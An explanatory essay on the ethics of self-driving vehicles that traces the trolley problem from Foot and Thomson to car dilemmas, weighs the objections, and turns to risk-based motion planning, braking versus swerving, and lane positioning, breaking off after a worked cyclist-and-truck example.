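# The Ethics of Self-Driving Vehicles: From the Trolley Problem to an Ethics of Risk

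## What does a self-driving vehicle decide, and how did the trolley problem come into it?

A self-driving vehicle does all the driving itself, at least under set conditions. Many writers call it an autonomous or automated vehicle. Its software controls how fast it goes, how much room it leaves beside a cyclist and when it brakes. These choices affect which people nearby might get hurt and how likely that is. The ethics of self-driving vehicles concerns how engineers should write that software and who else should have a say in it.

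The trolley problem, an older thought experiment from philosophy, shaped most of the early debate about self-driving vehicles. In a trolley case, someone must choose between two courses of action, each certain to kill known people. Many people who work on the subject now think that the small risks of ordinary driving matter more.

Engineers call these set conditions an operational design domain, meaning the speeds, types of road and surroundings in which a system can operate safely. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns against assuming that a car able to drive itself in one domain will manage in others. He notes that the systems that are both feasible and legal so far cover relatively clear and simple circumstances. Even so, the ethical questions are already practical. In 2018 an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. According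 to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, she was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

### The tram driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The trolley problem began with an example about a tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot used it to test a principle that Catholic writers applied in arguments about abortion, rather than to address transport. That principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even if it would be wrong to cause it intentionally.

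Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. In the second case, a mob holds five hostages and will kill them unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, but he could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Yet most people say that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

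According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs his victim to die and the driver doesn't. If the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". Foot once found this explanation convincing, but she came to prefer one based on the difference between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge can help the five only by injuring the one, and the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

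The same distinction applies to Foot's medical examples. A doctor may withhold a massive dose of a scarce drug from one patient to save five others who each need a fifth of it, since the choice is only about whom to help, but may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from the body.

Foot also observed that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. This uncertainty matters more for cars than it did for her own argument. She set it aside because she wanted to apply her answer to medicine, where outcomes are sometimes nearly certain.

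The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the trolley problem and found a flaw in Foot's account. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed who has to act. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by stands next to a switch that would turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. If she throws the switch, she kills a man, whereas if she does nothing, she only lets five people die. On Foot's view she should leave the switch alone, because the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue, but Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw it.

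If that is right, the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones. The surgeon, like the bystander, would be killing one person rather than letting five die. Thomson's puzzle was why the bystander may act but the surgeon may not.

Thomson sharpened the problem with a second case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everybody she asked said that this would be wrong, although the numbers of people saved and killed are the same as at the switch. She explained the difference by how the agent saves the five. The bystander at the switch takes a danger that already threatens people and makes it threaten fewer of them. Turning a trolley does not in itself wrong anyone, whereas pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he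 lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that she could not say why morality should make an exception for redirecting a danger, but she found it very plausible that it does.

More than twenty years later, Thomson gave up the judgment on which this discussion rested, that the bystander may turn the trolley towards the one workman. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) sets out the argument of Thomson's 2008 article, "Turning the Trolley", which adds a third option. The bystander can now send the trolley towards the five, the one workman, or herself. Thomson argued that morality doesn't require the bystander to give up her own life, but that if she won't do so to save the five, she may not sacrifice the workman instead.

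Without the third option, the bystander can no longer sacrifice herself. If she would have refused to die for the five, she may not make the workman die for them. Even if she would have agreed, the workman has not, so she must still leave the switch alone. Turning the trolley is then wrong, just as pushing the man off the footbridge is, and the trolley problem, which was to explain why the two cases differ, no longer arises.

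Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that Thomson confuses a person's character with the rightness of what she does. Suppose I am too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. I should still blacken someone else's toenail if that is the only way to save them, however badly it reflects on me. Whether I should act depends on the weight of the reasons, and five deaths weigh a great deal. This seems a strong objection to the step from "she can't decently think herself entitled to do it" to "she may not do it".

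Kamm also defends the bystander, and she considers a driver who can avoid killing five people only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge in front of the trolley. Pressing the button seems wrong too, even though the driver, unlike the bystander, would otherwise be killing the five himself. So it matters how the victim comes to die as well as who is acting.

Shaver reports that, despite her change of mind, Thomson still held that a driver like Foot's, who must kill either five people or one, has to turn towards the one. She gave the example of a car whose brakes fail with five people in the street ahead. The driver can steer right and kill one person, or left and kill himself. Thomson wrote that if he takes his hands off the wheel, he can't claim that he merely let the five die.

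### From the lever to the steering wheel

By then, others had begun to imagine driverless vehicles. Nyholm traces the idea to a 1996 book by Kamm, in which she imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to decide in advance whether it would ever run down pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital sooner. In 2009, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested in *Moral Machines* that driverless trains might make trolley cases one of the first tests of machine morality. Newspapers began linking trolley cases to self-driving cars around 2015, and the Moral Machine, an online survey, later put similar dilemmas to people around the world.

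The philosopher Jason Millar presented a typical car version of the trolley problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, near the mouth of a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

Millar called this the tunnel problem. He thought it had no single correct answer, and he mainly asked who should decide. For the passenger, it amounts to a decision about the end of her own life. Doctors leave such decisions to the patient, so he thought engineers should often leave this one to the passenger.

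Millar's case kept the forced choice and certain death of the trolley literature, but changed when and where the decision is made. An engineer has months to decide, while Foot's driver has only seconds, and this is much of why people took the comparison seriously. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that a human driver who swerves badly in a panic will probably not be prosecuted, because he had no time to think. A programmer who writes the rule a year or more ahead doesn't have that excuse. If the rule leads to a death, a critic could call the death premeditated homicide, or gross negligence if the programmer never noticed what the rule implied.

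Lin also answered the objection that the car should simply brake or hand control back to a human. Hard braking may be the more dangerous choice on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Some simulator experiments suggested that distracted people need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic around them, but a typical emergency leaves only one or two seconds.

None of this proves that real cars will face the tunnel problem, and many critics deny that driving has much in common with it. Part of the dispute is about what the software does.

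### How a vehicle picks its path

A self-driving vehicle has no lever with two positions. It runs through a chain of calculations and repeats the chain many times a second.

Sensors detect what is around the vehicle. Perception software classifies each object, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or truck, and estimates its position. A prediction model then assigns probabilities to the ways each object might move. A pedestrian at the kerb will most likely wait, but she might step out.

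Every stage adds uncertainty. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, list sensor noise, limited range, mistakes in classifying or locating objects, and not knowing what other people intend. Hidden areas also add uncertainty. A path close to a parked van has a slightly higher probability of collision because someone may be standing behind the van, which can be a reason to slow down before anyone comes into view.

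The motion planner works with these forecasts. It is the software that generates possible trajectories and selects one of them. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each moment along it, usually a few seconds long. In principle the vehicle could follow any of infinitely many, so a planner may compare a limited set of examples. It does so in two steps:

- It discards every trajectory that breaks a constraint. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be allowed, for example that the tyres can grip well enough to follow it or that it stays within the edges of the road.
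- It applies a cost function to the rest. A cost function is a formula that gives each allowed trajectory a number, and the planner selects the trajectory with the lowest one.

The number can reflect comfort, delay, fuel or anything else that engineers know how to measure. It can also include risk. Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm that it would do to that person:

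R(u) = p(u) × H(u)

Here u is the trajectory, p is the probability of a collision, and H is the harm. Both p and H depend on u, since a vehicle that passes more slowly is less likely to hit anyone and does less harm in a collision.

Harm means the estimated severity of injury to a person in a collision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The vehicle has little information for this estimate. It can't tell whether the people in another car are wearing seat belts, or even how many there are. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore use what it can observe: the type of road user, the approximate mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. From these they calculate the energy that a crash would transfer, which predicts the severity of injuries fairly well. Above an upper limit, harm is set to 1.

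For example, a self-driving car with one passenger might come up behind a cyclist on its right while a truck approaches on its left. The planner discards one of its four candidate trajectories because it runs over the kerb, which breaks a constraint. For each of the other three, the cost function adds the cyclist's risk, the passenger's risk and a penalty for lost time. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the truck driver, who would probably suffer the least harm in a collision with a car.

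| Trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Charge for delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 | 0.0005 × 0.4 = 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Pass close to the truck | 0.0005 × 0.6 = 0.0003 | 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Slow down and stay behind | 0.0002 × 0.3 = 0.00006 | 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |

The planner selects the second trajectory, and the car moves towards the truck. In all likelihood no one is hurt. But compared with the first trajectory, the second cuts the cyclist's risk to a quarter and quadruples the passenger's, and a shift of less than a metre could be enough to do that.

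The result also depends on the penalty the engineers assign to delay, which they can't determine by measurement. If they lower it from 0.0020 to 0.0005, the total penalty for staying behind the cyclist falls to 0.0006 and the car waits. As Lin puts it, people can't discover such values through science or engineering, so they have to set them and, ideally, agree on them.

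## Why do trolley cases fit driving badly, and what is said in their defence?

People use trolley cases in two ways. Some treat them as models of driving, and propose working out what the trolley driver should do and then programming the car to do the same in similar situations. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, call this view Trolley Optimism. Others use trolley cases to test moral principles. Someone who suspects that killing is worse than letting die can compare two cases that differ only in that respect, and see whether the right answer seems to change. Critics have mostly attacked the first use and defenders have mostly fallen back on the second, so it helps to ask which use each objection counts against.

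### Certain deaths and likely ones

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car carrying five people. A heavy truck leaves its lane and comes straight at them, and the crash would kill all five. The car could swerve onto the pavement, but it would kill an elderly man walking there.

This case differs from a trolley case because the outcomes are uncertain. The car's software may recognise the type of truck but has no information about its load, so it can only estimate the weight. The truck driver might steer back into her lane, or brake half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances depend partly on their age and health. The old man might step out of the way. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Many people would refuse to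 swerve if it were certain to kill the old man, but might think it right if the chance of killing him were 10%, or 1%, a question that trolley cases leave out. Noah Goodall, who proposed risk management as a better model, made a similar objection in the same year.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The theory gives each action an expected utility:

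EU(a) = Σ cr(w) × u(a, w)

Here a is an action and w is a way the world might be, for example one in which the pedestrian steps aside. cr(w) is the probability the software assigns to w, and u(a, w) is the moral value of what happens if the car does a in w. The sum runs over every w, and the best action has the highest total. Keeling argues that trolley cases bear only on u. He says they help to establish what makes an outcome better or worse, which people need to know even when they are unsure which outcome will follow. He defines outcomes broadly enough that killing someone can count as worse than letting someone die.

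Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a death the car causes by swerving counts ten times as much as a death it allows, and that the truck will certainly kill the five passengers if the car stays in its lane. The weighted expected harm of staying is then 5. If the pedestrian is sure to die, the harm of swerving is 10, so the car should stay. If he has a 10% chance of dying, the harm of swerving is only 1, and at 1% it is 0.1, so the car should swerve. The car should swerve whenever his chance of dying is below 50%. Keeling's model can therefore reproduce the shift in judgment that Nyholm and Smids use against trolley cases.

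However, it does so only because killing has a finite weight. Somebody who thinks that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden has no such number to put into the formula, and so learns nothing about a one-in-a-million chance of killing from a trolley case. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, makes a related point with an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium, and large building projects sometimes kill workers. If the city first asked whether it may exchange a worker's life for entertainment, it would never build anything. It actually has to decide how much to spend on safety, and that decision involves risk from the start.

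Basl and Behrends think the problem is easy to fix, since a trolley case could give the switch only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley. That seems right, though writing such a case already means starting to study risk.

### More than two tracks

A trolley at a junction can go one of two ways, but Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a car's planner has a continuous range of trajectories. A defender can answer that philosophers leave out the other options on purpose, because a third route that hurts nobody would remove the conflict they want to study. That is fair, but leaving options out can also distort the result. Thomson, for example, changed her mind about the bystander at the switch after she gave the bystander a third option.

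The planner also chooses repeatedly. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes this with a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model she expects self-driving vehicles to use widely. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the system knows the current state of the world. Each action it takes leads to a new state with some probability and brings a reward or penalty. A chess program can work like this because it has complete information about the board. A car's information is incomplete because its sensors miss things and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the readings.

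The software therefore assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities with every new observation. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less than immediate ones.

A car passing a parked van, for example, might initially estimate a 2% probability that someone is about to step out from behind it. It slows down slightly, which barely delays the trip. A moment later its camera detects a foot below the van's bumper, the estimated probability jumps, and the car brakes hard. Each of these choices has only a minor downside, and none is between two certain deaths.

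Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts whether a car could get into a true trolley case, because the crash must be unavoidable while the car still has enough control to choose its victim. If its systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If they work and a pedestrian steps out in front of a slow car, there is time to choose, but the passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the two harms are unequal. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car may not have enough control to choose. Himmelreich says only that the two assumptions "might" conflict, since this depends on engineering facts that he can't settle.

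Keeling mentions a fairly plausible exception, in which a bus on a two-lane bridge veers into the car's lane and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Himmelreich himself doesn't rely on the argument that such cases are rare. With enough driving, rare cases will occur, and engineers have to prepare the car for them. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, add that a car that crashes will do so in some particular way even if nobody wrote a rule for crashing.

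### What the sensors can't detect

In a trolley case we are told who is on the tracks, but a car has to find out who is in front of it. Davnall discusses a version by the philosopher Fiona Woollard in which three drunken pedestrians stumble into the road. No sensor on a car can establish that they are drunk, because illness or disability can also make people stagger. The Moral Machine survey included criminals and executives among its possible victims, and a car could identify those only by searching databases. A crash is over within seconds, so every car would have to collect this information constantly about everyone nearby, which Davnall considers a massive breach of privacy.

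Even the number of people can be uncertain. A car's sensors may detect three people in the road and two on the pavement, but miss one or two more standing behind the pair on the pavement. Hölzer agrees that current systems can't always count people accurately, and says that they can't reliably detect age, gender or social status.

Keeling accepts that this is a decisive objection to what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case and return the actions that the car may perform. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action, so it needs a list of the people involved and an estimate of each person's chances.

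Keeling defends a role for trolley cases by borrowing a distinction from utilitarian ethics. A criterion of rightness explains what makes an action right, whereas a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian can believe that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people to act from gratitude and kindness, because people who constantly calculate might produce less welfare. Similarly, a design team can accept a principle about who should bear harm and use it to compare designs, without making the car apply it during a crash.

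### Who caused the danger

Students who hear about the trolley problem often ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge. Nyholm observes that philosophy teachers usually tell them to set that question aside. In traffic, nobody can set aside the question of who is responsible for a crash. Google accepted part of the responsibility after one of its experimental cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility when a man died in a car running on its Autopilot system later that year, and Uber offered Elaine Herzberg's family a settlement.

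Nyholm and Smids distinguish backward-looking responsibility, for what has already happened, from forward-looking responsibility, the duty to shape what happens next. They think decisions about a car's software involve both. The philosopher Allen Wood rejects trolley cases for real-world ethics altogether. He argues that in reality the law keeps bystanders away from railway switches, and that the main question is how anyone let the situation arise. Nyholm and Smids think this goes too far, because unrealistic examples can still be useful in theory.

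Trolley cases also leave out how the danger arose, which hides differences in responsibility among the people at risk. In a 2020 paper that Nyholm discusses, Kamm points out that the people in her trolley cases are all equally innocent. On the road, one of the people at risk may have created the danger by driving recklessly.

Keeling replies that leaving one factor out of a trolley case doesn't make the factor under study irrelevant. If a case seems to refute the claim that only the amount of harm matters, a critic who objects that responsibility matters too has agreed that the claim is false.

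This works well when a trolley case serves as a counterexample, but less well for learning how much a factor matters. The difference between killing and letting die may be very important when everyone is innocent, but much less so if the person the car would kill had deliberately forced the truck out of its lane. A weight that people settle on in one setting may therefore be wrong in the other. New cases could include fault, just as, according to Basl and Behrends, a case could assume particular rules of legal liability. Nyholm reports that Hübner and White find useful material in the old cases, drawing on Foot's and Thomson's early papers to distinguish people who are already involved in a danger from those who aren't.

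### Ordinary driving

Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view. A human driver who isn't sure whether someone is about to cross just slows down, but engineers have to specify how much a self-driving car should slow. That depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are on that street at that hour. Engineers could train the car to imitate human drivers, but Himmelreich cites research suggesting that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when they yield, so the car would learn to discriminate too.

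One person's habits at crosswalks hardly affect the number of road deaths, but a fleet's driving style can, because all its cars run the same software. If a fleet passes 100 million crosswalks a day, a style that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone each time will kill about 36 more people a year. A more cautious style would slow traffic, and the way a car brakes and accelerates also affects its emissions. Trolley cases don't help with this trade-off because only lives are at stake in them. In the earlier example of the car behind a cyclist, changing the penalty for delay was enough to change what the car did.

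Trolley answers also don't carry over easily to new situations. A different choice may be right if the people's ages or their duties in traffic are different. Keeling doesn't really dispute this. He says that imagined cases on their own almost never give sufficient reason to accept a moral view.

Himmelreich and Keeling disagree more sharply about politics. Himmelreich argues that people will go on disagreeing about dilemmas, so society needs a fair compromise more than a correct moral answer. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the rules, but denies that acceptance is enough, because a rule's immorality would be a reason to reject it even if society had collectively chosen it for its cars. He adds that laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them.

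### One program for every situation

The driver in Foot's trolley case makes a single choice, while the people who develop a car's software choose how it will behave in every situation it meets. Nyholm and Smids note that lawyers, citizens and manufacturers all have a stake in the result.

Basl and Behrends base their main objection on this difference. They imagine two programmers preparing the examples from which a car will learn. One wants to devote half of the examples to unavoidable accidents, so that the car does the right thing in them. The other wants to leave those accidents out, because too much training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and get it into more accidents.

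Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet trained on dilemmas gets into 20 of them a year and kills one person each time. A fleet trained only on ordinary driving gets into two a year, but kills five people each time instead of one. The first fleet kills 20 people a year and the second kills 10. Someone who concludes from the trolley problem that we should save the greater number should choose the second fleet, even though its cars do the opposite of what the trolley driver should do.

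Basl and Behrends don't claim to have settled whether training on dilemmas would make a car worse at ordinary driving, which is an empirical question. The conflict is also less severe for a planner with an explicit cost function, since engineers can add a term to the function without retraining the software that recognises pedestrians. But such a planner usually applies the same weights in all its manoeuvres, so a weight chosen for the answer it gives in one dilemma will also affect how much room the car leaves beside every cyclist.

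### What an unrealistic case can test

Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. He argues that trolley cases can likewise isolate how one feature of an action affects whether it is permissible.

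Keeling applies this to *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, a 2019 preprint by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez. They wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that improvements in self-driving vehicles are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but says that criticising them for this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. He thinks they can show that harm isn't the only thing that matters.

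Keeling's example is a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the motorcycle away from them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, so it must matter whether the car does the harm or lets it happen. The example counts against the view that less harm is always better, at least for readers who share his verdict. It counts little against De Freitas and his co-authors, who called avoiding harm the main safety goal but not the only thing of moral importance.

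The philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair offer another defence in their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. As Hölzer reports, they treat trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind", where one can examine a single moral issue without the distractions of a realistic accident. In one of their cases, an empty car whose brakes have failed is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this is wrong, just as it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

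Keeling sets out a principle of Kamm's that would explain why. It permits saving the larger number when the same event also kills someone, as when a bystander turns the trolley, but it forbids killing someone as a mere means to saving the others. Manufacturers who accepted this could agree in advance that their networked cars will never use an occupied car as a barrier, without having to predict any crashes. Examples like this seem to offer the strongest defence of trolley cases.

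Hölzer criticises Paulo and Kirchmair for setting probabilities aside when they defend thought experiments, but then telling regulators that "probabilities matter". The two views are consistent, since a thought experiment can be just a starting point for regulation, as a laboratory result is for engineering. But Paulo and Kirchmair still need to explain how to get from thought experiments to regulation, and Hölzer finds their discussion of that step too brief.

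Kamm criticises many of the people who borrow her examples. According to Nyholm, she thinks that philosophers designed trolley cases carefully to bring out particular distinctions, and that many car dilemmas, including those in the Moral Machine, address different questions. A choice between running over three grandfathers and four toddlers may reveal people's attitudes to age, but it has little to do with when a bystander may kill one innocent person to save others.

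The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody has an independent way to check whether a moral verdict is correct. Himmelreich doubts that people judge well in situations so unlike the ones they know. He cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry that our intuitions about trolleys may respond to morally irrelevant details, which would make them unreliable evidence.

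### Should the car just brake?

Some engineers and philosophers think the dispute is unnecessary. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall gives the fullest argument for this view. She considers a car in good repair that cannot stop in time to avoid a collision. It will hit one object if it brakes in a straight line and another if it swerves while braking, and neither object is a vehicle. She argues that the car should always brake in a straight line.

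Davnall's argument starts with how tyres grip the road. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road doesn't slide over it, which gives more grip than sliding does. But this grip is limited, and braking and steering both use it. A car that swerves must therefore brake less, or it will exceed the limit and skid.

Less braking means a faster collision. Davnall cites Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander's finding that a pedestrian is more than five times as likely to die when hit at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and hit something sideways. In another study she cites, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact was 3% if the impact was frontal and 25% if another vehicle struck the side of the car. Davnall thinks the software will rarely have good enough information about the road surface, the kerb and what pedestrians will do next to justify a swerve.

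Geisslinger and colleagues object that the argument fails if the obstacles are at different distances. They give no figures, but a simplified calculation bears them out. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d slows from speed v₀ to v, where

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its tyres can provide at most 8 m/s² of acceleration for braking and steering combined. A person is standing 15 metres ahead. If the car brakes as hard as it can in a straight line, v² = 20² − 2 × 8 × 15 = 160 when it reaches the person, so it hits them at about 46 km/h.

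If the car swerves instead, it can brake at 4.8 m/s² and steer at 6.4 m/s², which together use all 8 m/s² of grip, since 4.8² + 6.4² = 8². Over 15 metres it moves about two metres sideways, enough to miss the person, but slows only to 58 km/h. It then straightens its wheels and brakes fully, but a second person is standing somewhere along this new path.

| Distance to second person, along the path | Impact speed after swerving | Impact speed with the first person if the car brakes straight |
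|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 58 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 21 m | 46 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 25 m | 35 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 31 m or more | Stops in time | 46 km/h |

Davnall's claim that straight braking always gives the lowest impact speed is false. It does when both people are equally far away, but if the person in the path of the swerve is more than 21 metres away, swerving leads to a slower collision, and from 31 metres it leads to none.

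However, the calculation makes swerving look safer than it is, because it assumes that the steering responds instantly, the surface is even and nobody moves. The swerve uses all the car's grip, so a patch of gravel could send it into a skid, and it leaves the car pointing about 17 degrees away from the direction of the road. The table doesn't affect Davnall's points about uncertainty, which make braking a good rule for most emergencies.

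In the row for 25 metres, the swerve reduces the impact speed by 11 km/h, but it also moves the danger from someone who was already in the car's path to someone who wasn't. No braking formula can settle whether that matters, which is the kind of question Foot and Thomson were arguing about. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a ban on such swerves on moral grounds. He argues that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed.

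Hölzer reaches a similar position from regulation and engineering. He wants braking to be the default until cars can estimate the dangers of swerving much better. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already points that way. As Hölzer summarises it, a vehicle may evade only under these conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
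- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

These conditions would rule out the swerve at 25 metres, because the car would hit the second person. They could allow it at 31 metres if the car had enough spare grip and a clear path. A default that allows such exceptions is easier to defend than Davnall's stricter rule.

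Davnall admits that her argument doesn't settle cases with several vehicles. If a truck is coming head-on, stopping does little to reduce the force of the crash, and with enough distance and a low kerb it may be safer to mount the pavement first. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind, braking hard may do more harm than running over the tarpaulin. The advice to brake also applies only once there is an emergency, so engineers can't use it to decide how fast the car should pass a parked van when nobody has stepped out.

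### Which objections also count against testing principles

Trolley cases are poor models of driving in almost every respect. But several of the objections to them don't count against using them as tests, because a test doesn't have to resemble a real accident.

| Objection | Trolley cases as tests of principle |
|---|---|
| Real outcomes are uncertain | Survive where harms have finite weights; give no guidance on small risks where a principle is an absolute ban |
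| A planner has more than two options | Survive, but an added option can change the verdict |
| Sensors can't supply the facts | Survive |
| The cases leave out who caused the danger | Survive as counterexamples; weights may not carry over |
| They don't help with ordinary or new situations | Survive, but only as part of an answer |
| Engineers choose a policy for all situations | Survive, if the principle then guides the choice of policy |
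| Intuitions about strange cases are unreliable | Fail, to the extent that the doubt is justified |

The doubt about intuitions is the most serious threat to this second use, and it would affect many other thought experiments in ethics. Unless that doubt is justified, trolley cases can give people reason to reject a simple rule such as "always minimise total harm". But an engineer can't use them to work out how much a cyclist's 0.1% risk should count against a passenger's 0.05% risk, or against two seconds of delay.

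## What is an ethics of risk?

An ethics of risk is about who may expose other people to a chance of harm, how large a chance, and for whose benefit. In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that people who study self-driving vehicles turn from trolley cases to risk management. Engineers and regulators already used it for dangers such as radiation and floods. Like Geisslinger and colleagues, they calculate risk by multiplying probability by harm, but they usually measure harm in deaths, which they can convert into money.

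The method can put a monetary value on a two-second delay. Goodall cited guidance from the US Department of Transportation that valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those rates, two seconds of one person's time are worth about 0.7 cents, the same as removing a risk of death of about eight in ten billion. A car with one passenger should therefore wait two seconds behind a cyclist if that lowers the cyclist's risk of death by more than this amount.

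Such sums are open to dispute because, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, any attempt to measure all harms on one scale, whether in money or in years of healthy life, depends on controversial value judgments. Goodall argued that these judgments are at least visible, since investigators can read the values in the software after a crash and change them. He also thought that strict rankings of rules handle chance badly. A car whose top rule is to avoid hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing one, when it could have braked and had a mild collision.

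### Where to drive in a lane

A car's position in its lane affects who is at risk. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), the psychologist Azim Shariff gave the example of a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If the car always keeps slightly closer to the bicycle lane, it is slightly less likely to hit other vehicles and slightly more likely to hit a cyclist. Nothing happens on almost every trip, but over millions or billions of trips, Shariff said, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". He and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

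Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compared the way self-driving cars distribute risk to an older dispute about bull bars, the rigid metal bars that some owners fit to the front of large cars. Bull bars protect the car if it hits an animal, but they make a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. European Union rules from 2005 required them to pass pedestrian-impact tests, which in practice kept rigid metal ones off new cars. Owners who fit bull bars don't choose a victim, but regulators still objected to shifting danger from people inside the car to people outside it. A self-driving car's rule about lane position could shift danger in the same way and would be much harder to spot.

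Engineers were already writing such rules. *Controlling Vehicle Lateral Lane Positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), a Google patent, describes a self-driving car with a truck or bus on one side and a small car on the other. The self-driving car moves off the centre of its lane, towards the small car. Goodall assumed it did so because hitting a small car does less damage, and he objected that over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes without having agreed to it. The patent's stated reason is instead that trucks tend to wobble. That makes the manoeuvre easier to defend, since the extra room prevents collisions, but the driver of the small car still loses some space.

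Dolgov and Urmson do consider severity. Their car gives motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians more room because a collision would hurt them more. It can treat its distance from a pedestrian as a constraint that it may never break, but pass closer to a guard rail or a small car if space is short. Their patent, which is about steering, shows that engineers were ranking road users by 2014, but not that any car on the road drove this way.

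### A cyclist, a truck and a passenger

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger often overtakes cyclists on a road with a truck in the next lane. It can pass close to the cyclist, or it can leave the cyclist more room by moving closer to the truck. The figures below are invented and much higher than real ones. For simplicity, we assume that a collision with the cyclist always kills the cyclist, a collision with the truck always kills the passenger, and the truck driver is never hurt, so risk is just the probability of death.

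| Position | Cyclist's risk, per million passes | Passenger's risk, per million passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Further away | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

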